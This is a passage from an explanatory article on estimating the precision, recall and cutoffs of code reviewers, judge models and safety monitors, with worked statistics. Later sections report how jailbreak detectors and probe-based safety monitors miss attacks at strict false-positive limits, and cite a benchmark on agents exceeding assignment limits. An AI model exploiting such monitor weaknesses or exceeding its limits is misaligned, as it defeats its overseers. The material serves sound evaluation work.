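OpenAI has also reduced false alarms by improving the reviewer that raises the flags. Trębacz and colleagues say their 2025 reviewer was influenced by CriticGPT, a model OpenAI introduced in 2024 to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT handled simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use. Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is fast, but it leaves out the code needed to tell how a change affects the rest of the program.

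GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms when it had only the changed lines and a default prompt. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Access to the repository lets a reviewer check whether another part of the program already handles a suspected problem, and running code lets it test its suspicion before commenting. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

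Developers can tell the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, which favors precision, or to share as many findings as possible, which favors recall. Choosing between these instructions is much like moving a cutoff. Repository access and code execution can improve both precision and recall at once, so a team should try them before deciding how much recall to give up.

Giving the reviewer more computation mostly reduced false alarms and made its confidence more accurate. It caught a large share of known serious problems even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. The test used problems that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so it can't show whether new findings are correct.

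The reviewer and the Codex code generator are the same underlying model, so shared mistakes are a particular concern. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less compute, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. They suggest that model-written code may be harder to verify, but shared blind spots could also explain the difference. Testing a reviewer built on a different model on the same bugs would help distinguish the two explanations.

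## Finding out which flags are true

A tool's precision depends on who decides which flags are true, and by what standard. At curl, nearly all of the OSS Scanner's reports were true if "true" meant a real bug, but few were if it meant a vulnerability. A team that wants to compare precision with a break-even probability has to choose the standard before anyone looks at a flag. The rest of the work is sampling and careful labeling:

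1. Write a definition of a true flag that a reviewer can apply without asking its author.
2. Draw a random sample of flagged cases to estimate precision.
3. Draw a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many problems the tool misses.
4. Have at least two people label the cases independently, without seeing the tool's score or each other's verdicts.
5. Measure how often they agree.
6. Settle the disagreements, and revise the definition if it caused them.

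### Writing the definition

A good definition of a true flag covers ambiguous cases. In *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, Kang, Aw and Lo (2022) checked whether developers had fixed the bugs behind FindBugs warnings that disappeared from their code. They counted a warning as actionable only if someone had removed it by fixing the bug, not through an unrelated change. Reviewers labeled a warning a false alarm if a code comment explained why the odd-looking code was intentional, and "unknown" if they couldn't tell.

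Reviewers labelled 49% of the 1,357 warnings they checked as actionable, 13% as false alarms and 38% as unknown. The true share of actionable warnings could therefore be from 49% to 87%. If the reviewers had been allowed only "true" and "false", their guesses would have hidden this uncertainty.

How uncertain findings are counted matters less when there are few of them. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that looks for methodological mistakes in scientific Python code. On code from 38 published papers, 85 of its findings were valid, 45 were invalid and 7 were uncertain. Precision is 62% if the uncertain findings count as invalid and 65% if they are left out.

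### Checking a sample of the flags

In *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems*, Idan, Cohen Galor and colleagues (2026) ran a dozen security tools on 126 code repositories. After filtering and merging duplicates, they had 2,827 findings. They reviewed a random sample of 360 and judged 80 (22.2%) to be false.

Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could reasonably be. For a share p in a sample of n independent cases, a simple approximation is

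p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.222 and n at 360, this gives 22.2% ± 4.3 percentage points, or 17.9–26.5%. Idan and colleagues report a slightly wider interval of 17.6–27.6%. Applied to all 2,827 findings, their interval means about 500 to 780 were false.

The 22.2% false-alarm share was measured after a cleanup that removed known false-positive patterns, among other things, so it doesn't apply to the raw scanner output. The reviewers checked only whether the evidence supported what the scanner reported, not whether an attacker could exploit it, so some of the other 77.8% may be harmless in practice.

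Reviewing 360 findings at 15 minutes each would take 90 hours. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many findings. A team can often review far fewer than 360, because it only needs to know whether precision is above or below the break-even probability. A sample of 90 would give an interval of about ±9 points, which is more than enough if precision is near 78% and the break-even probability is 19%. But average precision can be high even when some group of flags isn't worth showing, so the team should also sample flags with scores just above the cutoff.

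The formula assumes that each flag is right or wrong independently of the others. This assumption often fails because one misunderstood coding pattern can produce dozens of false flags in the same program. *CauSec* (Khan, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) studied 57,038 alerts from 558 Android apps and dealt with this problem by resampling whole apps. It repeatedly drew apps at random, kept all the alerts from each, and recalculated the result to see how much the result varied. For one tool, CryptoGuard, including alerts from third-party libraries could have lowered precision by as much as 5 points or raised it by as much as 14.

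Ignoring such clusters makes an interval too narrow. If the satellite sample had contained ten findings from each repository, and verdicts within a repository had a correlation of 0.1, the 360 findings would have been worth about 190 independent ones. The margin would then have been about 6 points instead of 4.3.

### Looking for what the tool missed

A sample of flags can't show how many problems the tool failed to flag. Suppose a judge model reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 200 of them. Reviewers check 100 of the flagged transcripts and find real misconduct in 25, which suggests about 50 among all 200. They then read 500 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts and find misconduct in one, which suggests the judge missed about 20. The judge therefore flagged about 50 of the 70 transcripts with misconduct, a recall of about 71%.

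That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single transcript. A 95% interval for one case in 500 runs from about 0.04% to 1.1%, which corresponds to 4 to 110 missed transcripts. Recall could therefore be from 31% to 93%, even without counting the uncertainty about the flagged transcripts.

Reviewers can improve the estimate by reading a larger share of the transcripts that scored just below the cutoff, where misses are probably more common. They must weight each transcript they read by the number it represents. If they read 400 of the 800 transcripts just below the cutoff and 100 of the 9,000 with lower scores, a miss in the first group counts as 2 and a miss in the second counts as 90. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a language model to search police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, weights its hand-checked reports in a similar way. The method works badly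 if the judge often gives misses very low scores, because each one that reviewers find in the second group adds 90 to the total.

### Agreement between reviewers

Independent labels show whether the definition works. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance if each reviewer gave the same number of each verdict at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

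Suppose two reviewers label 100 flags. They both call 40 true and 40 false, and they disagree on the other 20, with each calling 10 of those true. They agree on 80% of the flags. Each calls half the flags true, so they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Kang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.83 on the FindBugs warnings.

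Kappa can mislead when problems are rare. The next table shows two reviewers who each recognize 90% of real problems and wrongly report a problem in 5% of harmless cases. Their mistakes are independent, and only the base rate changes.

| | Half of the cases are problems | 1% of the cases are problems |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 86% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.13 |
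| If one reviewer reports a problem, chance that the other does too | 86% | 18% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both columns, but someone who saw only the 0.13 might conclude that they were careless or that the definition was vague. The 90% agreement overstates their reliability, since most of it comes from obviously harmless cases. The bottom row is the most useful because it shows that a single reviewer's report of a problem is weak evidence when problems are rare. A team should publish the counts for all four combinations of verdicts so readers can calculate any of these measures.

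Reviewers can settle disputes efficiently by reconsidering only the cases that at least one of them reported as a problem, either by discussing them together or by having a third person decide. In the table's example of 1,000 cases with ten real problems, that would be about 106 cases, including nearly all ten problems. The team should measure agreement on the original labels, before any discussion. If a dispute leads the team to change the definition, someone has to relabel the earlier cases using the new one.

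High agreement doesn't prove the labels are correct. Two reviewers who share a mistaken idea of what an attacker can do will agree and both be wrong.

### Where the verdicts come from

Human review is only one source of ground truth. Each source has its own bias, so the same tool can appear precise when checked against one source and noisy when checked against another.

| Source | What it shows | Main bias |
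|---|---|---|
| Running the code | The reported behavior occurs | Real bugs that are hard to trigger look false |
| Expert verdicts | A knowledgeable reader finds the flag convincing | Reviewers can be rushed or share a mistaken belief |
| Planted problems | The tool finds problems whose locations are known | Planted problems may be easier than natural ones |
| Later fixes | The warning is gone from a later version | Unrelated changes also remove warnings |
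| Fix rate | Developers changed the code after seeing the flag | Easy fixes count for more than difficult ones |

Expert verdicts are often the most flexible option, but they take time. For *CauSec*, one researcher labeled all 57,038 alerts in about 4.5 months of full-time work. At 160 hours a month, that is roughly 45 seconds per alert. This may be enough for repetitive alerts, but a single labeler's verdicts can't be checked for agreement with anyone else's.

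Planted problems measure recall directly, because the tester knows what the tool should find, but they predict precision much less reliably. On small test files written for its 66 detection rules, scicode-lint was 97.7% accurate. Its precision was 62% on code from the 38 published papers and 54% on code from a separate set of papers. Accuracy and precision are different measures, so the gap doesn't only reflect real code being harder, but Samsonau attributes it to conventions and structures in real code that the test files lacked.

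The 54% precision on the second set of papers is the better guide to new code because that set played no part in improving the rules. Samsonau had improved them using the errors on the first set, which raised precision there from 20% to 62% over three rounds. In both sets, a language model judged the findings, and it saw the tool's own explanation of each one, which could have made false findings more convincing.

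Testers also rarely know about every problem in their test material. In another test, a model wrote 50 programs containing 148 intended bugs. The tool found 85% of those, along with 27 unintended but real bugs. A tester who assumed the list of intended bugs was complete would have counted those 27 as false alarms. Khan and colleagues quote a similar admission from the developers of Seader, a tool that finds misused cryptography. The developers' answer key labeled only some of the insecure calls to a random-number function, so they counted the others that Seader found as false positives, which understated its precision.

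### How later fixes misled researchers

One way to label warnings without checking each one by hand is to compare an old version of a project's code with a version from two years later. If a warning has disappeared, a developer may have fixed it. If it is still there, it may be a false alarm. Researchers used this rule to label thousands of FindBugs warnings, then trained models to predict which warnings developers would act on. Published results showed precision of up to 98% and recall of up to 96%.

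Kang and colleagues traced much of this success to two mistakes in the experiments. The models used 23 characteristics of each warning, known as the "Golden Features". Five of them depended on the share of related warnings, such as others in the same file, that developers had fixed. The earlier researchers had calculated that share from the same later version that they used to label the warnings, and they had included the warning being predicted, which leaked the answers into the models' input.

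The other mistake was that many warnings appeared in both the training and test sets, because the researchers took the sets from two versions of each project, a few months apart. Removing the duplicates reduced the test set from 15,695 warnings to 2,615. A simple program that looked up a matching training warning and repeated its label had an F1 score of 0.75 on the original data, without learning anything about what makes a warning worth fixing.

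The standard model had an average F1 of 0.88 on the original data. Removing the five leaked features lowered it to 0.38, and removing the duplicates as well lowered it to 0.31. Kang and colleagues then rebuilt the five features using only information that would have been available at the time. With those features, the model scored 0.38, slightly worse than the 0.43 from labeling every warning actionable.

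The labels were also unreliable. The researchers checked by hand 1,357 warnings that the automatic rule had counted as fixed because they disappeared from later versions, and found that only 49% had clearly been fixed. The average share of warnings labeled actionable also rose from 40% to 54% when the researchers compared the code with a version from four years later instead of two.

Warnings that remain in the code aren't necessarily false either. In 11 projects where developers kept a list of warnings to suppress, the list covered only 31% of the remaining warnings on average. Many of the others may never have been examined. Kang and colleagues recommend using the project history to find candidates and having people confirm them. When they kept only confirmed fixes among the actionable warnings, the model's F1 rose from 0.39 to above 0.6, and the model then did better than labeling every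 warning actionable.

A team that trains a filter on its own triage history can make the same mistakes. It should train on older flags and test on newer ones, remove flags that appear in both sets, and give the filter only information that existed when each flag was raised.

### Fix rate and Amazon's alternative

Companies often track the fix rate, the share of flags that lead to a code change during the same review, because it requires no extra labeling. A very low rate suggests that flags are wrong or hard to act on. But the rate also depends on how easy the fix is. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of a password written directly into the code, which a developer can usually remove at once. Replacing a weak encryption method may require coordinated changes to other systems and take months, so flags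 for weak encryption get a lower fix rate even when they are right.

The fix rate can also fall because a rule has succeeded. Luo and colleagues studied five rules in CodeGuru Reviewer, Amazon's code analysis tool. One rule detects programs that open files and never close them. It flagged code from 246 developers, and 142 of them (58%) fixed the problem in the same review. Later, 62 of these developers submitted another change involving the same kind of file operation. The tool raised no flag for 48 of them, and only 4 of the other 14 (29%) fixed the problem. Developers who had learned the rule no longer received flags, so the fix rate mostly reflected those who disagreed with it or ignored it. For all five rules, the fix rate settled near 20%.

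Luo and colleagues therefore also count "true negatives", changes that use the relevant functions and draw no flag. In the second round of the file example, 48 of 62 changes (77%) were true negatives. The researchers also found that, among developers with at least three relevant changes, 19% mostly neither followed the file rule nor fixed its flags, compared with 81% for a rule about confirming who owns a storage location.

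This approach can identify rules that developers don't adopt, but it doesn't measure precision. A mistaken rule that is easy to satisfy would also produce many true negatives, and so would a rule that misses most of the problems it should catch. The study had no comparison group of developers who never saw the flags, so some of the developers it observed may already have known the right pattern. Luo and colleagues make no claim of statistical significance. A company could use true negatives to decide which rules to examine, then have people check a sample of each rule's flags.

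### Correcting the share of cases a judge flags

Researchers often want to know how common a problem is across thousands of transcripts that only a judge model has read. The share the judge flags is misleading because it includes false flags and leaves out missed problems. If the judge's recall r and false-positive rate f are known, the true rate b can be worked out from the observed rate q:

q = r × b + f × (1 − b)

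The right side adds the flags on real problems to the flags on harmless cases. Solving for b gives

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge flags 2% of 10,000 transcripts, with 85% recall and a 1.5% false-positive rate. The corrected rate of bad transcripts is (2 − 1.5) / (85 − 1.5), or about 0.6%. That means about 60 transcripts are bad and the judge caught 51 of them, so 149 of its 200 flags are false. If the false-positive rate were 2%, false positives would account for all 200 flags, and the corrected rate would be zero. At 1%, the corrected rate would be 1.2%.

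The false-positive rate therefore has to be known very precisely. If the 1.5% came from 15 false flags in 1,000 harmless transcripts, its 95% interval would be about 0.9–2.5%. The true rate of bad transcripts could then be anywhere from zero to 1.3%, even if the other inputs were exact. *Counting the Uncounted* describes the correction failing in the same way when about one case in 1,000 is real, because uncertainty about false positives outweighs everything else. It applies the correction only to a preselected group of reports in which real cases are far more common.

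The correction works better when problems are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Its detector flagged 26.1% of the skills. In a validation set of 200, it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones. The corrected rate was 26.5%, close to the observed rate, because the missed vulnerabilities and false flags nearly canceled out.

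A judge with very low recall may flag nothing in a batch that contains problems, so people have to read some unflagged cases to find out whether the batch is clean. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that detected only about a fifth of the problem patterns in conversations with customer-service-style transaction agents. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, so there was no rate to correct.

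An interval for the corrected rate must account for uncertainty in the observed rate, the judge's recall and its false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points, did this by simulation. It repeatedly resampled whole papers, drew new values for recall and the false-positive rate from the range its validation data allowed, and recalculated the corrected rate. Whenever the observed rate was below the judge's false-positive rate of 3.2%, it set the corrected rate to zero.

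The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new material as in the test. The detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study flagged difficult harmless sessions about three times as often as ordinary ones, so a correction based on ordinary sessions could be badly wrong for difficult ones. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of their assignments, applies the correction because its judge flags too much, but treats the corrected rate only as a secondary check. Its main results are a lower bound based on violations that software can verify and an uncorrected estimate that adds the judge's flags.

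### Combining human and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which dates from 2023, starts from a small random sample with human labels and uses the judge to reduce its sampling error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for a later version called PPI++:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the sample)

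Suppose people label 200 responses from a model and find that 20% are faulty. The judge flags 22% of the same 200 responses but 20% of the full set of 10,000. The sample therefore seems to contain a slightly higher share of faulty responses than the full set. With λ at 1, the estimate for the full set is 20% + (20% − 22%), or 18%.

If the judge caught 36 of the 40 faulty responses in the sample and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 160, the margin of error falls from about 5.5 percentage points with human labels alone to about 3.5 with the judge. Getting the same margin without the judge would take about 500 human labels. PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so if the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the judge has almost no effect on the estimate.

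PPI doesn't require the judge to be accurate, but the human labels must be correct, and the labeled cases must be a random sample of the cases being measured. It therefore normally needs new human labels for each model tested. Recall and false-positive rates measured for a Rogan-Gladen correction can be reused on other models if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on them.

There is no fixed minimum number of human labels, but rare problems require many. In the earlier example with a true rate of 0.6%, 1,000 random transcripts would contain only about six bad ones. Most of the judge's flags are false, so even with the best λ of about 0.25, adding its verdicts would help only about as much as 270 more human labels.

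### Testing whether a failure rate is low enough

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this. The test uses a small human-labeled set to measure the judge's errors and a large set that only the judge has labeled. The paper's main simulations use 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

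Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 25%. People label 100 responses and find 20 failures. The judge flags 18 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 acceptable responses, so its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 10%. If exactly 25% of all responses were failures, we would expect the judge to flag 10% + (90% − 10%) × 25%, or 30%, of all responses.

The test doesn't pass every model with a flag rate below 30%, because the recall and false-positive rate are only estimates. It subtracts a safety margin:

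1.645 × √(q(1 − q)/N + a²r(1 − r)/n₁ + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/n₀)

Here a is the 25% limit, q is the expected flag rate of 30%, N is the 10,000 judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the 20 failures and 80 acceptable responses that people labeled. With the factor 1.645, a model exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. The margin is 5 points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of the 10,000 responses, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%.

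Almost all of the margin of error comes from the small human-labeled set, so labeling another 10,000 responses with the judge would barely change it. The largest part comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, which a team can reduce by having people label a larger number of acceptable responses.

The judge must also be quite good for the test to be worthwhile. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which their test is more likely than one using only the same human labels to pass a good model. With a true failure rate of 20% and a limit of 25%, a judge with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate narrowly meets the condition. If the false-positive rate were 15%, the team would do better to use the human labels alone. In the experiments, methods based on PPI usually did better than their test. They defend it by saying that it shows how the judge's errors affect the result,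 which helps in choosing a judge.

The test assumes that human labels are correct and that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. A team that tries several judges needs to choose one using separate data, because the best performer's measured accuracy may be partly luck. According to the paper's abstract, the test controls wrongful passes in finite samples, but the theorem includes an extra error term that shrinks only as the samples grow, so the 5% is approximate.

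Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, as they often are in safety work. Rare failures also make their condition much harder to meet. With a limit of 1%, a true failure rate of 0.5% and 85% recall, the judge would need a false-positive rate below about 0.1% to improve on human labels alone. The judge in the transcript example has a rate of 1.5%, about 15 times as high.

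## Setting the cutoff and showing that it holds

Once a team has labeled some cases, it can decide how high a case has to score before the tool flags it. The score can be a judge model's rating of its own confidence, say from 1 to 10, or the probability that the model assigns to answering "flag" instead of "don't flag".

Hu compared these two kinds of score in six general-purpose models. The ratings were closer to how often the models were right, but the probabilities were better at separating correct verdicts from mistakes. Ratings are also coarse, which limits how low the false-positive rate can go. If 2% of harmless cases get a 10 out of 10, every cutoff that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least 2%.

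### Three ways to choose a cutoff

Suppose a bug-finding tool scores 1,000 code changes a week, and reviewers have checked one week's changes in full. The figures are invented.

| Score | Code changes | Real bugs | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Below 0.6 | 880 | 3 | 0.3% |

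The team could base the cutoff on the break-even probability, which was 19% for the two-hour bug in the earlier example. Changes that score 0.7 or more are likely enough to contain a bug, and those in the next group down aren't, so the cutoff is 0.7. The team could instead limit the false-positive rate to 1%. That allows at most nine false flags among the 970 harmless changes, which raises the cutoff to 0.8. Or it could flag as many changes as its reviewer can check. At 24 a day, or 120 a week, the cutoff falls to 0.6.

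| Rule | Cutoff | True flags | False flags | False-positive rate | Labor saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of at most 1% | 0.8 | 13 | 7 | 0.7% | 19.8 hours |
| Break-even probability of 19% | 0.7 | 19 | 21 | 2.2% | 24.5 hours |
| 120 flags a week | 0.6 | 27 | 93 | 9.6% | 8.5 hours |

The break-even rule saves the most labor because it is the only one that accounts for the time lost to false flags and missed bugs. Filling the reviewer's week adds 80 flags, of which 8 are real, and checking them loses 16 hours. This loss is easy to miss because the average precision at a cutoff of 0.6 is 22.5%, still above the break-even probability of 19%. If a missed bug took up ten hours instead of two, the break-even probability would be about 4%, and flagging all 120 changes would be the best choice.

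The other two rules need less information. A team can set a false-positive rate using harmless cases alone, which helps when it has few examples of real problems. A fixed rate also makes sense when false flags mainly harm other people, such as users whose requests the tool blocks. The capacity rule needs no labels, but it works better as a limit than as a target. A team can start from the break-even cutoff and raise it only if the tool produces more flags than people can check.

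### Calibration

The break-even rule uses the probability that a flag is true, and a tool's score may not be that probability. Calibrated scores match the share of cases that are real, so 70% of the cases scored at 0.7 have the problem. The scores in the example are far from calibrated. Only 10% of the changes scored at 0.65 contain a bug, so someone who read that score as a probability would wrongly place those changes well above the 19% threshold.

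To check calibration, a team sorts labeled cases into groups by score and compares each group's average score with its share of real problems. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Suppose the average scores in the example are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.02. The ECE is only about 7 percentage points because most changes have low scores that are nearly right, but the gap in the group just below the cutoff is 55 points. A team should therefore check the groups near its cutoff and not rely on the average.

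Those groups also need enough cases. Six real bugs among 20 changes is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%, so the true share could be below the break-even probability. The team would need to label about 70 changes in that group to be reasonably sure the group belongs above the cutoff.

All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. On average, they were 94% confident and right 74% of the time. A standard correction called temperature scaling converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant and converts the result back to a probability. With a constant of 3, a confidence of 95% becomes 73%. Hu fitted the constant for each model on half of the data. On the other half, the correction reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

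Temperature scaling keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't make a tool better at separating real problems from harmless cases. It also never moves a score across 0.5, so in the bug-finding example, a change scored at 0.65 would stay above 0.5 whatever constant the team chose. The team could fix this by replacing each score with the share of real bugs in its group.

Scores calibrated on a balanced test set are far too high when problems are rare. By the odds rule in the first section, if 1% of everyday cases are problems, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of only about 8%.

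### Keeping the false-positive rate below a limit

To get a false-positive rate of 1%, a team might run its tool on 1,000 harmless cases and choose the cutoff that flags ten of them. Because the test cases are a sample, the true rate is then about as likely to be above 1% as below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets with a limit of 5%. About half of the cutoffs kept the true rate within the limit.

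They propose a method that keeps the rate below the limit with a stated confidence. It belongs to Neyman-Pearson classification, which tries to catch as many problems as possible without exceeding a fixed false-positive rate. The team does the following:

1. Set aside n harmless cases that played no part in building the tool.
2. Choose the limit a and the acceptable chance d of exceeding it.
3. Score the cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
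4. Use the k-th score as the cutoff and flag only cases that score higher, where k is the smallest rank that satisfies

sum from j = k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − a)^j × a^(n − j) ≤ d

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The sum comes from comparing the k-th score with the ideal cutoff, the score that a share a of all harmless cases exceed. The k-th score is too low only if at least k of the n test cases fall below the ideal cutoff. Each case falls below it with probability 1 − a, and the sum is the chance that at least k of them do.

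The strictest cutoff the method can produce is the highest of the n scores. It is too low only if all n cases fall below the ideal cutoff, which happens with probability (1 − a)^n. The team therefore needs

(1 − a)^n ≤ d, or n ≥ log d / log(1 − a)

With fewer cases, even the highest score doesn't give the required confidence. The next table shows the minimum for 95% confidence.

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Harmless cases needed |
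|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A team with exactly the minimum number of harmless cases has to set the cutoff at the highest score among them, which may be so high that the tool misses most problems. With more cases, the team can use a lower cutoff. For a 1% limit, the cutoff can allow 4 false flags among 1,000 harmless cases (an observed rate of 0.4%) or 83 among 10,000 (0.83%), so the safety margin shrinks as the test set grows.

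A team can collect thousands of harmless cases without carefully labeling each one, because only the highest scores affect the cutoff. It can score 10,000 cases from its own traffic and read them from the highest score down, setting aside any real problems. The score of the 84th harmless case is the cutoff. Skipping this check would be risky at very low limits, because any real problems left in the set would push the cutoff up and the tool would miss similar problems later.

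*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical methods for monitoring a language model as it writes and found that calibrating a single cutoff was simple and effective. It also warns that a monitor is only as good as the score it uses. Limiting the false-positive rate does not guarantee that the tool will catch any particular share of problems.

Recall can be very low at strict false-positive limits. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals to find jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to elicit answers the model would normally refuse. With cutoffs set for a 1% false-positive rate, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across twelve types, although average AUROC reached 0.962. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a linear probe, a simple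 classifier trained on a model's internal activity, missed 107 of 344 harmful test requests at a false-positive rate of 10%, 270 at 1% and 338 at 0.1%.

Small changes to the cutoff can also greatly change how much a detector catches. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector that caught 11% of attempts at one type of attack on the Llama-2 model when its false-positive rate was 5.4%, and all of them when the rate was 7.6%. A team that chose 5% because it is customary would benefit from checking the rates on either side.

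### When a test finds no false alarms

The same reasoning applies if the cutoff is already fixed and the tool raises no false flags in a new test on n harmless transcripts. The highest false-positive rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the a for which (1 − a)^n = 0.05. For large n, this is very close to 3/n (the rule of three). Finding no false flags in 500 harmless transcripts therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% would still produce about 6,000 false flags among the 999,000 harmless transcripts in the first section's example, compared with 900 true flags.

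*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to tests that look for harmful outputs. Finding none in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful outputs, and finding none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. If a model's true rate were 0.1%, a test with 313 prompts would find none 73% of the time.

### Limiting the share of flags that are false

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the average share of false alarms among the cases flagged in a batch. It starts from each case's p-value, which is the chance that a harmless case would look at least as suspicious.

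Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculate the p-values by comparing each new case with n held-out harmless ones:

p = (1 + number of harmless cases that look at least as suspicious) / (n + 1)

This works with any score, calibrated or not. The procedure then sorts the m new cases from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives the case at rank i a limit of q × i / m, where q is the acceptable false-alarm share. It flags the last case whose p-value is at or below its limit, along with every case before it.

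Suppose a team has 199 held-out harmless transcripts and ten new ones, and accepts a false-alarm share of 20%.

| Rank | Harmless transcripts that look at least as suspicious | p-value | Limit | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 12 | 0.065 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 13 | 0.070 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 5 | 24 | 0.125 | 0.10 | No |
| 6 to 10 | 50 or more | 0.255 or more | 0.12 to 0.20 | No |

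The transcript at rank 3 is slightly over its own limit, but the team flags it because the one at rank 4 is within its limit. Among the four flags, fewer than one should be false on average. A particular batch can have more false flags, since the procedure controls the average over many batches.

Rare problems require a large set of harmless cases here too. With n harmless cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.005 in the example. If a team wants to raise 1,000 flags from a million transcripts with a false-alarm share of 10%, the last flag needs a p-value of at most 0.1 × 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 harmless cases.

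All the p-values depend on the same held-out harmless cases, so an unusual set distorts all of them. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the average false-alarm share. Some other methods fail, including Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to judge whether a batch contains any problems. If the batch is three times as large as the held-out set, a Fisher's test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 20% of the time.

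The average also covers many possible held-out sets, but a team normally has only one. If that set is unrepresentative by chance, the team's flags could be false too often in every batch. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 95%, but a tool that uses them may catch fewer problems.

A team that has labels for both real and false flags can control the share of errors more directly. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets a cutoff on a judge's uncertainty so that the share of wrong verdicts stays below a limit, with a chosen level of confidence. If the judge is too uncertain about a case, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, the case goes to a person.

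### Harmless test cases that are too easy

All of these guarantees assume that future harmless cases resemble the ones in the test. Tehabsim and colleagues set cutoffs for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to prompts that real users had typed. The false-positive rate of one detector, MTK, rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Cutoffs set on equally small samples of real prompts had lower false-positive rates, so the small number of prompts wasn't the main reason for the rise.

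Setting the cutoffs on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to 3.2–5.4% but also reduced recall. On Llama-2, the average share of attacks it caught fell from 97% to 57%, so much of the earlier recall had come from a cutoff that flagged far too many harmless prompts.

Harmless prompts that look suspicious cause even larger errors. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), cutoffs that flagged about 1% of plain harmless prompts flagged 30–40% of harmless prompts with unusual wording. Flag rates can differ even between two sources of real conversations. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* set cutoffs to flag 1% of one collection of user chats, and the same cutoffs flagged 2.0–3.6% of another.

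The usual sign of this problem is that the tool flags more everyday cases than expected and triage finds that most of the extra flags are false. Some excess could be bad luck, so it helps to calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes an agent monitor with a cutoff meant to keep the false-positive rate below 10%. The 95% upper bound on that rate was 8.9%, but the monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7%. If those cases had been like the harmless cases used to set the cutoff, the chance of a result that high would have been about 0.2%.

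To re-test, a team should draw harmless cases from its own recent traffic and set the cutoff again. It should also report the false-positive rate separately for the kinds of harmless case that look most like real problems, because a low average can hide a very high rate for one group of users.

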